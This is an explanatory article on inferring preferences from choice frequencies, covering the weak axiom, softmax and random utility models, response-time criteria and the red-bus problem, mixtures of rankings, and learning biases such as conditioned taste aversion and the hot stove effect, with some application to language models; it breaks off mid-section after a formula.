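# Inferring preferences from how often an agent chooses: what choice frequencies show and where they mislead

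## What does it mean to infer a preference from choices?

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often want to know the preferences of an agent, which may be a shopper, a pigeon or a computer program. A preference is the agent's ranking of one option over another. Researchers often have little evidence of it except what the agent does, so they watch the agent choose and attribute to it a ranking of the options that would explain its choices. Economists call a preference inferred from choices alone a revealed preference.

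An experimenter might offer an agent the same two options, A and B, a hundred times. If the agent picks A eighty times and B twenty times, its choice frequency for A (the share of times it picks A when A is available) is 80%.

An observer would like to infer whether the agent prefers A to B, by how much, and whether that preference will hold next week or when a third option is available. Each inference needs its own assumption. To infer the ranking, the observer must assume that the agent's errors don't favor one option; a sticky lever for B, for example, would inflate the count for A. Inferring the size of the preference requires a rule that relates differences in value to choice frequencies. To extend the result to new situations, the observer must assume that the agent's values don't change with its surroundings. All three inferences also depend heavily on the agent knowing what A and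 B are.

### Samuelson's idea and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start from choices and leave hidden preferences out. Economists of the time explained what people bought by the utility they got from it, but *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that most of them thought nobody could measure utility. Samuelson thought this gave the subject shaky foundations. His remedy was a single restriction on behaviour: a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. Guala notes in *Preferences* that the 1938 article doesn't use the expression "revealed preference". Samuelson introduced it ten years later.

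This restriction is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. Under the axiom, an agent that picks x from a menu containing y must never pick y and pass over x when both are available.

Suppose an agent picks the apple from a bowl with an apple, an orange and a pear, and picks the orange when the bowl holds only an orange and a pear. An observer can infer that the agent ranks the apple first, the orange second and the pear third. If so, the agent should take the apple when offered only the apple and the orange, a menu nobody has tried yet. If it takes the orange, no single ranking accounts for its behaviour, because the apple would have to rank above the orange when the pear is in the bowl and below it when the pear is not.

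The axiom is attractive because it's enough by itself. If an agent always picks something and obeys the axiom on every menu, its choices define a ranking that covers every pair of options and contains no cycles, and it always picks from the top of that ranking. Hausman sketches the proof in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. The interesting step starts with an agent that has picked x with y available, and y with z available. Suppose it now chooses from all three. If z is acceptable, the axiom makes y acceptable too, and if y is acceptable, so is x. So x is acceptable whatever the agent picks, which means it ranks x at least as high as z. A failure of the axiom is less informative. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, observes that the choices may not define a proper ranking, or may define one that doesn't account for what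 the agent picks, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

A person can also break the axiom without making a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple from the fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. These choices break the axiom, but they are reasonable, because the apple is the last piece of fruit in the first case and leaves another piece behind in the second. The conflict disappears once the observer describes her options that way, but the observer can't learn from her choices alone that this is the right description. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes more generally that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives,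 values or norms.

The opposite danger is redescribing options too freely. As Hausman notes, an agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x is no longer inconsistent if the observer treats "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different options. If observers can always do this, no behaviour could count against the theory. Some principle has to limit which differences between options count, and the choices don't supply it either.

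Samuelson's framework works poorly for an agent that picks A over B eighty times in a hundred and B over A the other twenty. If each menu is supposed to have one answer, the agent has broken the axiom. If a menu may have several acceptable answers, then both A and B are acceptable, and the standard construction makes the agent indifferent between them, just as it would if the split were 99 to 1. The frequencies, which made the record look informative, have no effect on the result.

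### From frequencies to numbers

To use the frequencies, the observer needs a behavioural model: an assumption about how an agent's values turn into its choices. AI researchers have a standard way of setting this up. A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation; the record suggests a policy that picks A with a probability of about 0.8 when the menu is A and B. A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes or actions, and researchers use it to represent what an agent pursues, or what they trained it on. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way: it starts with observed behaviour, assumes a behavioural model, and estimates the reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,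 trace this to the revealed-preference tradition in economics, and describe the usual assumption as one of approximate maximisation, in which the person observed more or less maximises a sum of rewards over time. (Several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, which is a problem in its own right.)

The most common behavioural model in this field is the softmax choice rule, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a noise level, the temperature T. For two options,

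$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{U_A - U_B}{T}\right).$$

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the agent takes the better option approaches 1, and as the temperature grows without limit, that probability approaches one half. In the record, the odds of choosing A over B are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so at temperature 1 the utility of A exceeds that of B by about 1.39.

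That number depends on the temperature we assume. At temperature 2 the same eighty picks give a gap of 2.77, and at temperature 0.5 a gap of 0.69, so a careless agent with a strong preference can leave the same record as a careful agent with a mild one. The rule still lets us compare preferences, as long as the noise stays the same. Suppose this agent also picks A over a further option, D, 60% of the time. That gap is 0.41, less than a third of the gap between A and B, and by subtraction D beats B by 0.98. So the agent should pick D over B about 73% of the time, a prediction an experimenter can test.

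Softmax also implies that the odds between A and B stay at 4 to 1 whatever else is on offer. If we add an option C with the same utility as B, the agent should pick A two thirds of the time, with B and C sharing the rest equally. That's reasonable if C is something new, but if C is just B in a different wrapper, one would expect A to keep its share and B and C to split B's original 20 percent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this independence from the other options among the rule's theoretical attractions, but they think noise of this kind is too simple a picture of how people fall short of their own preferences. Even predicting choices among three options from choices between two therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

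### A disposition or an evaluation?

So far, "preference" has meant whatever ranking or number fits the choices. Whether it is anything more has long been disputed. On one view, a preference for A over B is nothing more than a disposition to choose A over B. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this as the right reading of decision theory, on which an agent prefers A to B if it chooses A over B, or would if it faced the choice. On this view, the eighty picks are a sample of the preference itself.

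On the other view, choices are only evidence of preferences. Hausman takes preferences to be subjective states that cause choices in combination with beliefs. He has argued that to prefer A to B is to judge A better, taking everything relevant into account. Sen had earlier complained about how much economists wanted from a single ranking. His 1977 essay *Rational Fools* (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006) describes a person whose one preference ordering is supposed to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do and describe his actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks. He thought that a person who had no use for the distinctions between them must be a bit of a fool.

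The two views give different answers when the agent has a false belief. Suppose an agent sees a prize put in box A, and someone moves it to box B while the agent is away. The agent comes back and opens A, which is empty. An observer who knows where the prize is, and who reads preferences straight off choices, has to conclude that the agent prefers nothing to the prize. In fact, the agent wanted the prize but was wrong about where it was. Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, but nobody would infer that he preferred dying to eloping.

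More data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent chooses between the boxes a hundred times, nobody opens them until the end, and it picks A eighty times. Let p be its confidence, the same on every round, that the prize is in A, and let V be the value it puts on the prize, with an empty box worth zero. The softmax rule now applies to the boxes' expected utilities, which differ by (2p − 1)V. At temperature 1, this difference has to equal 1.39 to match the eighty picks. An agent certain that the prize is in A fits if V is 1.39, and an agent only 75% confident fits if V is 2.77. An agent that thinks the prize is probably in B, with p at 25%, also fits if V is −2.77, which means it is trying to avoid the prize. Guala describes the general problem as a circle, since an observer can infer preferences from behaviour only by knowing beliefs, and beliefs only by knowing preferences.

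Defenders of the dispositional view, such as Thoma (2020) in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accept that the observer must know enough about the agent's beliefs to describe the options properly, but deny that the observer must also know its motives. In the first box story, the agent believed it was choosing "the box with the prize over the box without", so its choice should be described that way rather than as "an empty box over a prize". Under that description, the choice reveals the agent's preference correctly. As Beck sets out the proposal, a description has to fit what the agent believes about its options, and it has to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it present or absent.

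Beck objects that if believing an option has some feature changes what the agent picks, this is presumably because the agent cares about that feature, so a list of the features that matter is already a list of what the agent prefers. Beck seems right about what the list contains, but this may be less of a problem for Thoma than Beck suggests. An experimenter can find out which features matter by changing what the agent believes and watching what it picks, without any theory of why. That wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to avoid the mind altogether, but Thoma wants a theory that covers habit, impulse and long deliberation, and that applies to rats and pigeons as well as people, while leaving open how each of them arrives at a choice.

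Leaving that open creates a problem, which Beck illustrates with one of Thoma's own examples. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary mornings because she likes the taste, and tea before important meetings to calm her nerves. An observer who sees only ordinary mornings will record coffee every time. "She prefers coffee to tea" summarizes those choices accurately, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, and it will wrongly predict what she drinks before the next meeting. Someone who holds the dispositional view can reply that her disposition always included the meetings and the observer had seen too little of it. If so, the disposition covers choices that nobody has observed, and the observer needs some idea of what lies behind it to guess at them. Hausman argues more generally that people can predict hypothetical choices but not observe them, so these choices are no firmer as evidence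 than the preferences they were meant to replace.

In practice, both camps need much the same information about what the agent believes. They disagree about cases where the beliefs are right and the behaviour is perfectly regular. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person with clear desires who, through some fault in his "operating system", always chooses what satisfies them least. His choices always obey the weak axiom, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his real one. On the dispositional view, he prefers what he picks, and a forecaster needs nothing else to predict his next choice. Rubinstein and Salant reply that economists also make claims about people's well-being, and that it would be absurd to base those claims on his choices.

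## Does choosing an option most of the time show that it is preferred?

Whether choosing an option most of the time shows that the agent prefers it depends on the kind of noise in its choices. Under the noise that the softmax rule assumes, an agent choosing between two options picks the better one with a probability above one half. Under other kinds of noise, which the wider family of models that includes softmax allows, the agent can pick the worse option more often.

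### Random utility models

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, and chance adds a disturbance to it on every occasion. The agent picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. For two options x and y, the momentary gap is

$$v = [u(x) + \varepsilon_x] - [u(y) + \varepsilon_y],$$

and the agent picks x whenever v is positive. The disturbances average out to zero, so the average of v is u(x) − u(y), the underlying difference in utility. Modellers then choose a shape for the disturbances. Normally distributed disturbances give the probit model. Independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) give softmax, which economists call logit.

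The disturbance can represent different things. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) mention errors in perceiving the options, temporary changes in taste, and differences between people when a record pools many people's choices.

### Why 80% may not be enough

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also state a result that specialists know well but rarely spell out. An observer who assumes nothing about the shape of the noise cannot tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher utility. The frequency of x is the probability that v is positive, but the difference in utility is the average of v, which depends on how large the positive and negative values are as well as how often each occurs.

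Suppose an agent chooses between two cafés, x and y, every day. On a given day, x is worth 1 more than y with probability 0.8, and y is worth 6 more than x with probability 0.2, so the agent goes to x 80% of the time. But x's average advantage over y is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so x has the lower average utility. If the agent had to choose one café permanently, it would do better with y.

An observer can rule this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric, meaning that a disturbance of a given size is as likely to favor x as y. Choosing x more than half the time then implies that x has the higher utility. Logit and probit both make this assumption. It fails if the agent's errors lean one way, as they do when it tends to pick the first option listed and x is always first, and it can also fail when the agent makes no errors.

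Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20 and otherwise nothing. The agent's utility for an amount m is m raised to the power α, where α measures its appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The agent takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But when α is above 1, it values the 20 so highly that the lottery's expected utility, averaged over all values of α, is higher than the sure payment's by about 0.05.

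That conclusion depends on how we compare utilities on a bold day with those on a cautious one. The formula gives one unit of money a utility of 1 every day. We could instead give 20 units a utility of 1 every day, by dividing each day's utilities by 20 to the power α. No choice would change, but the average would now favor the sure payment, again by about 0.05. So when the noise comes from changing tastes, neither option has the higher average utility until we fix a common scale. Someone who takes a preference to be a disposition to choose might say that the average is irrelevant, and that the agent has a 60% disposition to take the sure payment. That view is consistent, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know which option would be better for the agent.

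Assumptions about noise can affect the conclusions of ordinary research too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman on risky choices, in which rivals to expected utility theory did better than it if the noise was assumed to have the same spread in every choice. On the same data, they did no better when the spread was allowed to differ between choices.

### Using the time a choice takes

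Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose measuring how long people take to choose, instead of relying on the assumption about noise. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when the options are further apart, both in judging which of two numbers is larger and in matters of taste such as favorite colors. A quick choice of y therefore suggests that the person valued y much more than the alternative at that moment.

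Let p be the frequency of x. Let F(x)(t) be the share of x choices that the agent makes within time t, and F(y)(t) the same for y. If p is at least one half, the criterion for saying that x has at least as high a utility as y is

$$F(y)(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F(x)(t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes this easier to read: by any deadline, the agent must have picked x at least as often as y. To check a record of a hundred choices, an observer can sort them from fastest to slowest and keep a running count for each option. The criterion holds if the count for x never falls behind the count for y. (With real data, one stray fast choice of y shouldn't decide the matter, so the observer needs a statistical test.)

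The criterion works because a choice within time t means the gap is larger than some size s. So it requires that, for every s, the gap is at least as likely to favor x by more than s as to favor y by more than s. If that's true, the average gap can't favor y.

The café case does not meet this criterion. Suppose the agent takes two seconds to choose when the gap is 1 and half a second when it is 6. After one second, the agent has made all the y choices and none of the x choices, so F(y) is 1 and F(x) is 0. The criterion requires 1 ≤ 4 × 0, which is false, so the observer rightly draws no conclusion. (Strictly, the model needs some probability everywhere between −6 and +1, but a small amount there would hardly change the numbers.) If the gap on the bad days were −1 instead of −6, both kinds of choice would take equally long, and the criterion would require 1 ≤ 4 × 1, which is true. The average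 gap would then be 0.6 in favor of x, so the observer would be correct to conclude that the agent prefers x.

In the café case, this criterion can't show that y is better. To do that, y would have to be ahead at every deadline, and by the end of the record x is ahead 80 to 20. Response times can confirm the majority choice or leave the question open, but they can't overturn it.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that in one existing dataset the response-time criterion reveals a preference for slightly more than 60% of the choices that people made inconsistently. That is a decent result for a criterion that doesn't assume symmetric noise. The remaining cases cast some doubt on that assumption, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that symmetric noise always produces data that meet the criterion, provided that larger utility gaps between options lead to faster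 choices. The failures must therefore come from asymmetric noise, response times that don't follow the gaps, or too few observations.

The criterion assumes that a gap of a given size produces the same speed whichever option it favors. The sticky lever from the earlier example would violate this assumption. If the lever for B is hard to push, choices of B will be both rarer and slower, and that pattern easily satisfies the criterion. Benkert and colleagues show how an observer who suspects such a lag can adjust the times for one option before comparing them, and they suggest trying several adjustments when the size of the lag is unknown. They also warn that people may answer some questions on instinct and others after reflection, which changes the times for reasons unrelated to the gap.

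In the lottery example, response times settle which scale to use, as long as we accept that the scale governing speed is also the one that matters for preference. If speed depends on the gap as the original formula measures it, some of the lottery choices will be the fastest of all, and the criterion won't confirm that the sure payment is preferred. If speed depends on the rescaled gap, the fastest choices will all be for the sure payment, and the criterion will confirm that it is preferred.

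### Does a machine have a response time?

A program that compares two stored numbers takes the same time however close they are. Similarly, a language model that answers immediately computes the probabilities for its next word in roughly the same number of steps whether two answers are nearly tied or far apart. The response time of such systems therefore doesn't show how close the options were.

Reasoning models are a better candidate, because they write intermediate text of varying length before they answer. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts more likely broke a hate speech policy, a question with no correct answer. When both posts contained the same slur, which removed the most obvious difference between them, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306%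 more. One would expect this result if the length of a model's text is comparable to a person's response time.

The link was much weaker for single decisions, where human times and lengths had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.19, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged them over pairs with the same type of offensive language. The response-time criterion needs the times of single choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that it usually still works despite random variation in those times if the utility noise is symmetric. A difference in timing between the two options would be more serious. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar difference in estimation questions where answers on one side of a threshold counted as "bad": most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. If a model is slower to accept y than x for the same gap in utility, the criterion will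 confirm a preference for x too easily.

The length of the reasoning text is also a doubtful measure of when the model decides. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average after the last change. The point where the answer settles might be a better measure, but in about half of the multiple-choice questions the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning, so those questions would all get a response time of zero. Length seems good enough for finding hard comparisons in bulk but too crude for the criterion.

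### Frequency and strength

Even if the noise is well behaved and the majority choice is the better option, the frequency doesn't show how much better it is, because the frequency also depends on the temperature. With the utilities unchanged, halving the temperature squares the agent's odds of 4 to 1, so it picks x 94% of the time. Halving it again gives 99.6%. Doubling the original temperature gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. An agent that picks x 94% of the time may therefore prefer x no more strongly than one that picks it 67% of the time.

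With language models, the temperature is partly a setting that the person running the model uses to control how randomly each word is picked. If the model gives a one-word answer, halving that setting squares the odds of one answer over another. An observer can avoid sampling by reading the model's scores for the possible answers directly, but treating those scores as utilities still assumes a temperature.

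At temperature zero, a language model gives its top answer every time, so its choices don't vary when a question is repeated. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model to language models' choices and argues that this is still legitimate at temperature zero because the random term then stands for unobserved differences between dilemmas. That is defensible, but in that case the "noise" measures what the analyst left out, and a more detailed description of the dilemmas would shrink it. Willingness to pay, the study's real target, is less vulnerable to this problem. It is the utility of a view divided by the utility of a dollar, and changing the temperature multiplies both estimates by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

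Ratios work only if the noise is the same for every comparison, and some comparisons are harder than others. Benkert and colleagues recall an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Almost everyone offered a choice between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar will take the dollar, but the same people may waver between Paris and Rome. If choice frequency measured strength of preference, the dollar would matter more to them than the choice of city. People take the dollar so reliably because they don't have to weigh anything against it. Response times don't correct for this, because people also make the easy choice faster.

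When comparisons are similar in kind, response times do carry information about the strength of a preference. If an agent quickly picks a over a reference option, and slowly picks b over the same reference, then a is probably further ahead of the reference, and the agent should pick a over b. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, tested this on two datasets in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. Their method, which assumes symmetric noise, correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices not used for estimation. The standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%. Response times did not improve predictions of how often people would take a gamble. Those predictions also required assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair, and the method's advantage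 disappeared under that assumption.

### The red bus and the blue bus

With more than two options, the frequencies also depend on how many of the options are alike. Softmax has trouble here, as it did with the option in a different wrapper, because it is a case of Luce's rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. The rule gives each option a positive weight w, and the probability of picking x from a menu M is

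$$P(x \mid M) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{z \in M} w(z)}.$$

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and catches a red bus the other half, so the two options have equal weight. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and the commuter doesn't care about color. Luce's rule treats the blue bus as a third option with the same weight, so it predicts that driving will fall from half the time to a third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and take each color of bus a quarter of the time. With buses in nine colors, the rule would predict driving only a tenth of the time.

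Luce's rule can also mislead an observer who infers preferences from choice frequencies. An observer who arrives after the repainting sees the commuter choose the car 50% of the time and each bus 25%. Luce's rule implies that the car has twice the weight of either bus, which is a utility gap of 0.69 in softmax at temperature 1. But the commuter split trips evenly between car and bus before the repainting, and only the paint has changed. The car is chosen most often because the buses divide their share.

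Random utility models in general can handle this. Softmax goes wrong because it treats the disturbances to the two buses as independent, when a commuter who can't face the red bus one morning won't want the blue one either. If the disturbances move together, the two buses split the share that a single bus would get.

A record with the same shares can also come from two people. One nearly always drives, the other nearly always takes the bus and ignores its color, and the observer has pooled equal numbers of their trips. Each person's choices follow Luce's rule, but the pooled record doesn't. Economists model this with a mixed logit. *How Do Consumers Really Choose* (2025) explains that this model lets preferences vary from person to person, so the odds between options are no longer fixed. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a proof by McFadden and Train that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate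 any random utility model as closely as we like. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the record contains several preferences.

### One preference with errors, or several preferences?

A single agent can also have several preferences and act on different ones at different times. When there are only two options, an observer can't tell this apart from noise, because either could lead the agent to choose one option 80% of the time. Adding a third option helps the observer distinguish them.

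An agent might rank x over y over z on 80% of occasions and reverse that ranking on the other 20%. It would pick x over y, y over z, and x over z 80% of the time each. A softmax agent that matches the first two figures must pick x over z 94% of the time, because the difference in value between x and z is the sum of the other two differences. An agent that has one ranking but presses the wrong button 20% of the time also gives 80% for all three pairs. Offering all three options at once distinguishes the agents. The agent with two rankings picks x 80% of the time and z 20%, and never picks y, which is in the middle of both rankings. The softmax agent picks x, y and z about 76%, 19% and 5% of the time. The agent that presses the wrong button sometimes gets y by mistake.

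Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, turns this into a general method. Her example is a restaurant with ten main dishes. Diners take frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good chef, so they choose dishes that are hard to prepare when frog legs are available and easy ones when they aren't. Their choices follow a softmax rule with a little noise. The best single ranking accounts for only 47% of the choices, so the diners look erratic if they are assumed to have one ranking. Two rankings account for 93%, and a third adds only about 3 percentage points. Explaining every choice would take six.

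Liang's method penalizes each additional preference, so the observer adds one only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise count as errors. She proves that, with enough data and the right penalty, the method very probably finds the true number of preferences, provided that the preferences differ enough and the errors are scattered. Identifying the preferences themselves is harder. Even without errors, most sets of several rankings imply the same choices as some other set, and the observer needs to know something about the circumstances of each choice to tell them apart.

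If the 20% of choices that go against x are errors, someone acting for the agent should ignore them and always supply x. If they come from a second preference, always supplying x gives the agent the wrong thing one time in five, and it would be better to find out what triggers that preference.

Mixed preferences can be mistaken for inconsistency caused by difficult comparisons. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines the idea behind the Paris example, that people choose inconsistently when options are hard to compare, and finds that differences in preference alone explain the observed departures from standard models well. Noise can also be mistaken for a change of preference. In a preference reversal, people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down, as if their preferences depended on how they were asked. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences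 in the Presence of Noise* (2026), nearly all the published results fit stable preferences with symmetric noise, if both the preferences and the noise can differ from person to person.

There is some evidence that language models' choices reflect a mixture of preference orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models make the same pairwise comparisons repeatedly in four tasks. A mixture of several orderings plus noise often explained the models' inconsistencies better than a single utility for each option. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, models that disagreed overall could still share some of the underlying orderings. A single ranking fitted to a model with several orderings averages them and may not match any of them.

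Several priorities can also influence a single choice. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person must choose between saving their mother and a thousand strangers, and in the other, between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If the experimenter insists on an answer, both could produce a frequency near one half, because the person is torn in the first case and indifferent in the second. Standard random utility models represent both as a small difference in score plus noise. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when that answer doesn't distinguish being torn from being indifferent.

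## Can one bad experience look like a settled dislike?

The random utility models above treat each choice as a separate draw, so a longer record gives a better estimate of what the agent prefers. This assumption fails when one event changes every later choice. The best-studied case is conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill after tasting something avoids that flavor from then on.

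The psychologist John Garcia studied the effects of radiation on rats for the US Navy in the early 1950s. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), he noticed that rats that had drunk from plastic bottles before getting radiation sickness later refused water from plastic bottles but would drink it from glass ones. Garcia guessed that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats connected with their sickness. He tested this with saccharin water, which rats normally like much better than tap water.

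Garcia, Kimeldorf and Hunt describe experiments of this kind in their 1961 review, *The use of ionizing radiation as a motivating stimulus*. Rats drank either saccharin water or tap water during a single six-hour session, in which they received one of two doses of gamma rays or a sham exposure. Afterwards, in their home cages, they could choose between the two drinks. The rats that had drunk saccharin during radiation strongly avoided it, and the effect lasted more than four weeks. All the other groups still preferred saccharin, including the rats that had drunk tap water during radiation, so radiation alone had not put them off sweet drinks.

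Psychologists call this lasting change in behaviour after one experience single-trial learning. It contradicted the learning theory of the time. Gradowski recounts in *From fringe to mainstream* that theorists held that an animal connects two events only if they occur close together and repeatedly. But Garcia (1981) reports that delaying the illness by up to 30 minutes had little effect on the aversion. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes a later experiment in which rats still showed some avoidance when the X-rays came 12 hours after the drink, although the result at that delay was marginal. Evolution could easily favour such learning, since an animal that needs several doses of a poison to learn to avoid it may not survive.

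An observer can easily miss the cause because of the delay and because the saccharin was harmless. American Scientist gives a human example. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, and they later ate less of it than children who hadn't had the two together, though nothing about the ice cream itself would explain the difference.

Suppose an observer starts watching one of Garcia's rats the day after the radiation and sees it refuse saccharin a hundred times. Those refusals are good evidence that it will refuse again. They are much weaker evidence that saccharin is bad for the rat, or that rats like this one dislike sweet things, because they all result from the same six-hour exposure. If the rat had been in the sham group, it would probably have chosen saccharin nearly every time. For these two questions the observer has a sample of one,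 and would learn far more from seeing a hundred rats with separate histories refuse once each.

### Equal tastes and opposite records

The same thing can happen without any illness. Suppose one option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, and another always pays 0. The risky option is worth 1 on average. Suppose also that a large group of agents all value these payoffs in the same way, and that each agent judges the risky option by the first result it gets. About half get +3 and choose the risky option every time afterwards, while the rest get −1 and never choose it again.

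After a hundred rounds, an agent in the unlucky half has chosen the risky option 1% of the time. Under the softmax rule at temperature 1, that implies a utility gap of about 4.6 in favor of the sure option, although by the agent's own values the risky option is better by 1. Looking for several preference rankings in the data makes the error worse, because two opposite rankings fit the pooled record almost perfectly even though all the agents have the same tastes. Response times don't help either if an agent's speed depends on what it believes the options are worth, because the unlucky agents believe the sure option is better.

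Keeping a running average instead of judging by a single trial isn't enough to fix this. Suppose each agent averages all its payoffs so far and gives up on the risky option as soon as the average falls below zero. Half of the agents still leave after the first trial. The others start with a 3, but some leave later after a run of losses, so about 54% eventually give up for good. Requiring every agent to complete ten trials before it may leave reduces this to about 8%.

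### The hot stove effect

An agent that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underestimates an option stops choosing it and so doesn't find out that it was wrong. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

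People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Researchers usually attribute this to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty, but Denrell and March point out that learning from experience can produce the same behaviour, because it is biased against risky or new options. The bias is weaker in agents that learn slowly or imprecisely, but they are also more likely to stick with options that really are bad.

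The bias can appear even if an agent never abandons an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers learners that try an option less after a bad start, like an animal that searches for one plant but sometimes comes across another. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. The mean of these estimates is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative, although the true value is 0.

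To see why, take one learner whose first two samples average +1 and another whose first two average −1. The first learner's two samples add up to 2, and the ten further samples add nothing on average, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. The second learner's samples add up to −2, and it takes only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad ones count for more in the end. When the cutoff is the true mean, the general formula for the bias is

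$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)},$$

where k is the number of first samples, h and l are the numbers of further samples after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias is proportional to σ, so a standard deviation of 5 makes it −0.705. Options with variable payoffs therefore suffer most. With enough further samples after a bad start as well as a good one, the bias disappears.

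A learner that takes a plain average ignores how small its sample is, but the problem also affects learners that account for sample size. Denrell shows this with Bayesian learners, which start from the correct distribution of values for options of this kind and give small samples less weight. If payoffs and values are normally distributed, and learners take more samples the higher their first estimate is, more than half of them end up with a belief below the average value of such options. Learners that start low gather little further evidence and mostly stay low, while those that start high gather a lot, and some of them discover that their option is poor. Beliefs are still right on average because a smaller number of very favorable ones balances the many unfavorable ones.

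Most members of a group of rational agents with identical tastes can end up thinking poorly of an option that is no worse than average. Le Mens and Denrell prove in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) that systematic errors can arise even when agents process their information perfectly and know how their choices shaped it. A rational agent wants good outcomes as well as accurate beliefs, so sometimes it isn't worth trying an option again just to check whether it is as bad as it seemed.

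### Learning that looks like risk aversion

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that learning can make a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about average payoffs, appear to avoid or seek risk. Even with an optimal learning policy, such an agent may learn to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one whose payoffs are distributed symmetrically around the same average. If the uncertain option usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally pays far less, the agent may instead appear to seek risk.

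The agent may even come to prefer a sure option that is worse on average. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe a case where the safe option always pays 1 and the risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates the value of each option and, after each trial, moves its estimate for the chosen option a fraction α of the way toward the payoff it received. It chooses by softmax at temperature T. In the long run, it picks the safe option more often than the risky one whenever α(1/T + 1) is greater than 2. If α is 0.5, this happens at any temperature below one third.

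Writing out the long-run odds in this model shows what an observer would make of such an agent. If the risky option has mean μ and variance σ², and the safe option pays s, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{risky})}{P(\text{safe})} = \frac{1}{T}\left[(\mu - s) - \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\alpha)\,T}\right].$$

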